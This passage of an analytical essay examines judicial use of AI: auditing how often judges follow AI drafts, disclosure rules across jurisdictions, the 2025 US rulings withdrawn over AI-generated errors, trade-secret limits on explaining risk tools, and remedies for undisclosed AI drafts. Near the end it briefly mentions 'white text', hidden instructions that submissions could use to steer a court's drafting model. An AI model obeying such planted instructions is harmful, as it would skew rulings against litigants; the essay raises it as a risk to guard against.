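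The judge's option to switch off the AI's advice has the least evidence behind it. It protects a judge who knows that a number will influence her, but judges who defer without noticing have no reason to use it. A court could instead switch the advice off for unusual offences, where wrong recommendations seem to do the most harm.

### When judges agree with nearly everything

Courts can also audit how often judges follow the software. If judges sign 995 of 1,000 drafts unchanged, their review altered at most five outcomes, but they were not necessarily careless, because the drafts may have been good or the cases easy. With a chatbot, a judge can keep asking for new versions until the draft says what she wants, so an audit has to compare her ruling with the first draft, not the last.

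The rate becomes informative once the court knows how often the drafts are wrong:

errors that got through ≥ wrong drafts − departures

If judges departed from five of 1,000 AI drafts and 40 of the drafts were wrong, they corrected at most five of the errors and issued at least 35 wrong rulings. If only three drafts were wrong, the same agreement rate is compatible with the judges having caught every error. A lower agreement rate is not reassuring in itself either, since judges may depart from the good drafts and sign the bad ones.

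To estimate the number of wrong drafts, a second judge could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's drafts. At 14 minutes a file, the pace of the students who audited the Los Angeles judgments, 200 files would take about 47 hours. If eight of the 200 drafts were wrong, the true error rate could be about 2 to 8 percent. Even at 2 percent, at least 15 of the 1,000 rulings would be wrong.

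The court should also withhold the advice in some cases, as in the Dane County trial. If judges agreed with the software in 70 percent of cases without seeing its advice and in 99 percent after seeing it, that would be strong evidence that the advice influenced them, though not that it led them to wrong decisions. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a litigant could also use such figures from the court's own audit to argue that the software makes the decisions.

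Audits can backfire if the figures for individual judges reach the people who decide on promotions. Judges might then sign drafts they doubt, or reject a few good ones to look independent. Publishing figures only for whole courts avoids most of this, but makes it harder to help a judge who has stopped checking the drafts.

### Four minutes for 55 pages

None of these measures works without enough time for review. A research attorney in Los Angeles has about four minutes for a default judgment file, which averages 55 pages. That leaves a little over four seconds per page, or less than 20 seconds for each of the more than a dozen requirements to verify.

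An assistant saves some time, but not enough. The law students in the experiment took about 50 seconds per requirement without it and 37 with it, nearly twice the time attorneys have. Attorneys know the files better and are presumably faster. If they needed 15 seconds to open each cited page and confirm the fact, a dozen requirements would take three minutes. That would leave one minute to check everything the assistant did not cite, where omission errors occur.

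A court with no money for more lawyers could divide the same time differently. It could give one file in ten, chosen at random, a full 14-minute reading without the recommendation, and the other nine just under three minutes each with the assistant. The average would still be four minutes, and the court would learn how often its software is wrong. The nine debtors whose files got about a minute less would have a fair complaint unless the court used the results to improve the assistant or argue for more staff.

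## What parties and the public may know about AI in a court

People whose cases went through a court's AI software may never learn that the court uses it, even if the court audits the software and can learn how often its drafts are wrong. Official texts often promise these people "transparency", which can mean five things: a public list of the court's AI systems, notice that AI played a part in one's own case, access to the recommendation, information about how the system works, or reasons in the ruling that show the AI's influence.

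### Five kinds of openness

| What the court reveals | Who needs it most | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems it uses | Journalists, legislators, lawyers' associations, researchers | Ask who tested a tool, or object before the court buys it |
| That AI played a part in the case | The parties | Check the ruling for typical AI errors and ask for more information |
| The recommendation | The parties, before the ruling | Correct a wrong input, or argue that the proposal does not fit the case |
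| How the system works | Defence experts, auditors, researchers | Test whether it is wrong about whole groups of people |
| Its influence on the reasons | The losing party and the appeal court | Judge whether the court was right to follow it |

A court can disclose some things about its use of AI without disclosing others. Eric Loomis saw his COMPAS score and heard the judge mention it, but the company that made the tool kept the weights secret. The parties in Cartagena could read the judge's exchange with ChatGPT, but only in the ruling. Defendants with a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score in New Jersey get more information. The defence should have the score at the hearing, anyone can look up the point tables, and a judge who departs from the recommendation has to explain why.

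Information about an AI recommendation is most useful before the hearing. A lawyer who knows by then that a program has suggested a ten-month sentence can point out that it counted somebody else's conviction. If she first learns of the suggestion from the ruling, she has to appeal, and her client may be in prison in the meantime. A bare notice that AI assisted the court is the least useful. The woman with the disputed 900-euro phone bill cannot do much with it, but without it she would not know to ask for more information.

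The case file does not always show that technology was used. In her report to the United Nations, Satterthwaite gives the example of police who identify a suspect through facial recognition and then have a witness pick him out from a set of photographs. If the prosecution relies only on the witness at trial, the defence has no reason to question the software's match.

Public information matters most for faults that nobody can see in a single case. Poland assigns cases to judges with a program whose source code the authorities have not published. Satterthwaite reports that the program once gave 56 cases to one judge in a single draw and few or none to others. A litigant whose case went to that judge would not have noticed the imbalance. Satterthwaite also reports that a Warsaw court has referred the system to the Court of Justice of the EU.

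### What the rules let a litigant find out

The broadest rule is paragraph 61 of the CEPEJ guidelines, under which courts should document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making and the parties have a right to know which elements of the ruling it assisted. If a program summarised the witness statements and the judge wrote the legal reasoning alone, the parties should learn that. Paragraph 51 also calls for all parties to have equal access to AI outputs, which may mean that they can see the recommendation, or only that a court may not show it to just one side. The guidelines don't specify whether the judge must volunteer the information or may wait for a request, or what happens if nobody provides it. Only the parties have the right to know how AI was used, so a journalist could not rely on it.

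The rule in England and Wales is nearly the opposite. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. They must still read the underlying documents, and they are personally responsible for what appears in their name. Lawyers who use AI responsibly usually need not mention it either.

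Other countries differ on whether courts must disclose their use of AI. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, New Zealand's judges need not disclose that they used a chatbot, while Colombia's courts must state whether and how they used AI in a decision, and which tools they used. California's judges should consider disclosure when they use generative AI to create content for the public. *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that some American courts have only an unwritten policy that amounts to "don't ask, don't tell".

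In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may mention this in the text but doesn't have to, under Resolution 615 of 2025 from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Such a log could help trace a fault through hundreds of rulings. But the provision gives litigants no right to see the log, and the log doesn't cover a judge's use of a chatbot on a private phone.

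UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, issued guidelines for courts in December 2025. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* lists transparency and auditability among their 15 principles, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain advice for both judicial organisations and individual judges. A draft from May 2025, which the Victorian commission quotes, was unusually concrete. Under that draft, judges should disclose generative AI when they use it to write text that may have legal consequences, and should put the chatbot's words in quotation marks with a citation. This works much better for a paragraph pasted in unchanged than for a draft the judge has rewritten three times, and it would not cover a recommendation that she followed but wrote up in her own words.

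The Victorian Law Reform Commission's proposals reached parliament in February 2026, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Victorian Law Reform Commission releases Australia’s first inquiry into AI use* (2026). Its *Recommendations* would have courts publish a list of their AI tools and update it every year. Courts would also notify people whose rights are significantly affected by a decision that AI made or "materially influenced", and explain to them how it was reached. But the commission advises against making individual judges disclose tools that merely support their work. The scheme therefore requires courts to distinguish support from material influence, which is hard when a tool's high score sways a judge from probation to a year in jail.

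The Supreme Court of Victoria had told the commission that it would not support disclosure of AI that only supports decision-making, because a court's reasons "stand on their own" and an appeal can correct errors in them. Its guidelines, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026), ban generative AI for judicial decision-making but allow court-approved tools for summaries, chronologies and help with research. Judges should tell staff how much of the staff's AI use to disclose to them, but there is no duty to tell the parties. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's note *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* describes the guidelines as implementing the commission's recommendations for judges, although the proposed committee to oversee AI across the courts did not yet exist.

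The EU's AI Act contains three relevant duties for high-risk systems. They should take practical effect in December 2027, along with the oversight duties. Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Article 49 requires public bodies to register their use of the system in an EU database. If a decision based on the system's output significantly affects someone, Article 86 lets them demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

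Each of these duties has a gap. Article 26(11) protects only natural persons, so a court would not have to tell a small company suing over an invoice about the tool. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, and a court could reply that the judge decided independently and merely agreed with it. A judge who privately asks a general chatbot probably triggers none of the three duties, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The database has a closed section for law enforcement, which would probably include a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The public could then look up a program that drafts payment orders but not one that helps decide who goes to prison, even though the second seems to need public scrutiny more.

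Suppose a court-approved program drafts a ruling against a woman suing her landlord. The judge reads the draft, changes a few sentences and signs it. The table shows what she would learn under each rule.

| Rule | Would she learn that AI drafted the ruling? | Would she see the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ guidelines | Yes, including which elements | Perhaps |
| England and Wales | Not as a rule | No |
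| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Only if the judge chooses to say so | No, though the court logs the use |
| UNESCO's draft of May 2025 | Yes | Only the parts the judge kept, in quotation marks |
| Victorian commission's proposals | Yes, if AI materially influenced the result | No, but she would get an account of how the court decided |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | No duty to tell her | No |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | No, but she could ask what part the program played |

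### Two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a case that a teachers' federation and others brought against state officials. According to MeriTalk, the order named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. The defendants asked the court to clarify or correct the order, and the court replaced it three days after issuing it.

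On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. On 22 July the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion, which Grassley (2025) summarises in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, cited quotations that did not appear in the decisions named, and gave the wrong outcome for several earlier cases. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the lawyers did not mention AI. Neals withdrew the opinion and in late August issued a corrected one, again refusing to dismiss the case.

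The judges' explanations became public in October, after Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both of them. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile public information from the case file, and that the court had then posted an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. A second law clerk now checks every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases. Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. He has since put his ban on such use in writing and added further levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

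These cases give some support to the Victorian court's view that reasons can be assessed on their own, since the lawyers found the errors without knowing about the AI. But the errors were easy to recognise, because lawyers tend to notice when a ruling misquotes their own client. They would have found it much harder to notice that a draft gave too little weight to a contract term. A debtor without a lawyer might not even have noticed an invented precedent.

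A duty on judges to tell the parties about AI use would not have helped in the CorMedix case, because the intern had not told the judge. Any such rule has to first require staff to tell the judge. In New South Wales, judges should require their associates and researchers to disclose their use of generative AI.

Wingate also removed the faulty order from public view and declined to restore it, because he did not want litigants, especially those without lawyers, to cite it. The clerk's office keeps a copy, and another is attached to a motion. Stamping "withdrawn" on every page would have addressed most of his concern and still let the public examine the mistake.

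The federal judiciary had sent all judges interim guidance on AI on 31 July, a few days after these errors came to light. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, notes that the judiciary has not published the guidance and that the public knows its content from the office's letter to Grassley. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, indicated that more guidance could follow within a year.

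### Should judges have to disclose?

The best-known argument against disclosing AI use is an analogy with law clerks. Clerks have long drafted rulings for judges, who do not tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk wrote. The judge signs the ruling and answers for it, and the losing party can challenge the reasons regardless of who drafted them. If this is acceptable for a clerk who recently finished law school, it is not obvious why a program should be treated differently.

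Another argument is that judges need privacy to think. The Supreme Court of Victoria relies on judicial privilege, which keeps work between judges and their associates confidential. A judge may want to ask a program for the best argument against her provisional view, and she might not ask if the losing party could read the question. Judges in Victoria told the commission that they worried about their searches and prompts becoming known.

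A label can also cause trouble over a minor use of AI. A losing party who reads that AI assisted the court may appeal even if the program only corrected the spelling. If every use requires a label, most rulings will soon carry one. More than 60 percent of the federal judges who answered the 2025 survey had used an AI tool in their work, and the citation checker in Wingate's chambers has AI built in. Judges may not know when to apply the label. OlarteMoure cites UNESCO figures showing that 44 percent of the judges and other court professionals surveyed had used AI, but only 9 percent had received training.

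Disclosure may also put honest judges at a disadvantage. In experiments, people rate decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. A judge who discloses using a chatbot risks some of that distrust, which a judge who hides using one avoids unless somebody finds out.

The case for disclosure starts with the ways an AI program differs from a clerk. If a clerk misunderstands a deadline rule that decides 2 percent of a judge's 300 rulings a year, the judge will issue six wrong rulings that year. If a program used by 200 such judges makes the same mistake, they will issue 1,200, and each will look like an isolated error. An appeal court that corrects one will not know about the others unless somebody has recorded which rulings the program drafted. The program's supplier may also sell it to banks and debt buyers, whereas a clerk normally works only for the judge.

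Another reason to publish what the court's program does is equality between the parties. A debt buyer that files thousands of claims can work out from the results how the program reads a contract, and adapt its forms. A debtor with a single case can't do this. Satterthwaite warns that such repeat players may gain an advantage from the systems courts use for administration. Publication would not make the parties equal, but it would give the debtor's lawyer or a legal aid office information they could use.

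CEPEJ wants procedural rules to oblige the parties to report their own use of generative AI, with sanctions if they don't. Sarah Smith, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, imposes a similar duty on lawyers and thought it would be unfair to expect less of herself, so she published a statement of how she uses AI, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. She mainly uses a legal research tool to find law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in her rulings, and does not let it establish facts or apply the law to them. One statement for all cases takes little work and does not single out any ruling, but a litigant cannot learn from it whether AI found a weakness in the ruling against her.

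On balance, the arguments against disclosure justify not labelling every use of AI, but not hiding a recommendation. A judge's private questions to a program resemble a conversation with a clerk. A risk score, a proposed sentence or a draft that decides the case is closer to an expert's report, which the parties can usually see and dispute. Under a sensible rule, the court would give the parties any output that proposed all or part of the outcome, and tell them if the judge relied on an AI summary of the evidence. Spelling, transcription and searches would need only an entry on the court's public list. The court would keep a confidential log of the prompts, which an appeal court could examine privately if a party had a specific reason for suspicion.

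This rule would also have drawbacks. Judges would have to classify what they received, and some would make mistakes or err in their own favour. Parties shown a recommendation before the ruling would need time to respond, which is reasonable for a prison sentence but hardly for 30,000 default judgments a year. In those cases, a court could probably do no more than send a notice with the judgment and offer to supply the recommendation. To discourage pointless appeals, a legislature could provide that disclosure alone is not a ground for appeal.

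### Trade secrets

Suppliers often refuse to reveal how a system works, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Satterthwaite reports that American courts have admitted evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire, in 200 criminal cases, while its developers claimed trade secret protection for the source code.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered such a claim in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

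The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For the 21-year-old car thief in the PSA example, the explanation could be that his new-arrest score would have been 3 instead of 5 without the pending charge. He could understand that and would know which fact to dispute.

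The Court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access in each case. National law may not settle the matter in advance by always putting trade secrets first.

The judgment applies directly to few court rulings, because it concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a ruling that a judge has really considered does not. The separate directive on criminal matters has no matching clause on the logic involved. Other courts could still copy the method of having an official examine a formula in private, but that official may miss flaws that a defence expert, who is not present, would see. An explanation of one score also cannot show whether the tool overestimates the risk posed by 21-year-olds in general.

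Idaho went further in a 2019 statute on pretrial risk assessment tools. The public may inspect, audit and test the documents and data used to build or validate a tool. If a court considers the tool in a criminal case, a party to the case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. Neither the tool's builder nor its user may withhold this material from a party as a trade secret. A researcher could therefore check whether a tool is inaccurate for 21-year-olds, for example, and a defendant could use the results.

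Companies may not invest in tools that they have to give away, but a foundation can pay for a good formula and publish it, as one did with the PSA, and a state is free to buy only from suppliers who accept its terms. The statute's narrow scope is a more serious problem, since it would not cover COMPAS at a sentencing hearing or a program that drafts rulings.

Extending Idaho's rule to language models would achieve little, because nobody can learn how a model will treat a tenancy dispute by reading billions of numbers. CEPEJ's paragraph 74 goes too far by allowing only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes. On a strict reading, this excludes the systems its guidelines are about. Parties would get more use from the exact instructions the court gave the model, the version it used, the documents it searched and its error rate in tests. They should also be able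 to rerun their own case several times with one fact changed, since a model's answers can vary.

If courts publish a drafting program's instructions, however, lawyers can write submissions to suit it, whereas nobody can change an old conviction to get a better PSA score. The English guidance already warns judges about "white text", instructions that a computer can read but a person cannot see. Courts could publish the test results for everyone and show the instructions only to the parties' experts, under a duty of confidentiality.

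### Hidden use, correct ruling

Suppose a court requires judges to disclose AI drafts. A judge lets a program write the ruling that a woman owes a phone company 900 euros, and tells nobody. A year later, the use of the program comes to light in the court's log. An appeal court reads the file and concludes that she does owe the money.

The argument for letting the ruling stand is that a new trial would not change the outcome. The phone company did nothing wrong, and a new trial would penalize it for the judge's silence. American appeal courts generally disregard errors that did not affect the parties' substantial rights. The corrected CorMedix opinion reached the same result as the withdrawn one, so CorMedix's lawyers received accurate reasons but still have to litigate the case.

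The European Court of Human Rights has taken a stricter view of a similar problem. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court had sent the Swiss Federal Court one page of comments on an appeal, and nobody showed them to the man who had appealed. The Court found a breach of Article 6 and attached little importance to whether the comments had affected the result. It reasoned that litigants' confidence in the courts depends partly on knowing that they could respond to every document in the file. However, it held that the finding of a breach was sufficient compensation for the non-financial harm.

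The parties' right to comment on an AI recommendation depends on whether it is more like a clerk's memo or a comment from outside the court. Nobody has a right to comment on a clerk's memo, but the parties may answer outside comments that reach the judge. A recommendation from a supplier's program seems closer to an outside comment, particularly if the judge adopted it. No judgment appears to have settled the question.

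If hiding the use of AI has no consequences, a duty to disclose will mainly burden the judges who obey it. One answer is to discipline the judge. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. A reprimand may deter other judges, but it does nothing for the woman with the phone bill. CEPEJ calls for specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions but does not describe them. It also proposes state liability, which would bring her little, since a correct ruling may have caused no harm beyond her legal costs.

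The remedy should depend on what the program did and whether the case has one right answer. If the program only tidied the grammar, correcting the record is enough. The phone bill dispute has one right answer, so a judge who has not seen the draft could read the file again at the state's expense, and the ruling would stand if the answer were the same. In sentencing, ten months and twelve may both be lawful, so an appeal court that approves of twelve has not shown that a judge deciding for herself would have imposed it. The defendant should then get a new decision from another judge. The same applies to a conviction if nobody can tell whose reasons the ruling contains. The appeal chamber in Chubut reasoned roughly this way when it ordered a new trial.

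After five years, a court could reasonably refuse to reopen the case the phone company won, because the company should be able to rely on the result by then, but it could hardly refuse to reopen the case of a person who is still in prison.

Undisclosed AI drafts are harder to remedy across many cases than in one. If a court's log showed 1,200 undisclosed drafts in cases about unpaid bills, the court could not easily rehear them all. It could have other judges decide a random 100 of the cases without seeing the drafts. Even if they agreed with every ruling, up to about 3 percent of the 1,200 rulings, affecting some 36 people, could still be wrong. The court would therefore have to write to everyone affected and offer a fresh reading of the case to anyone who asked.
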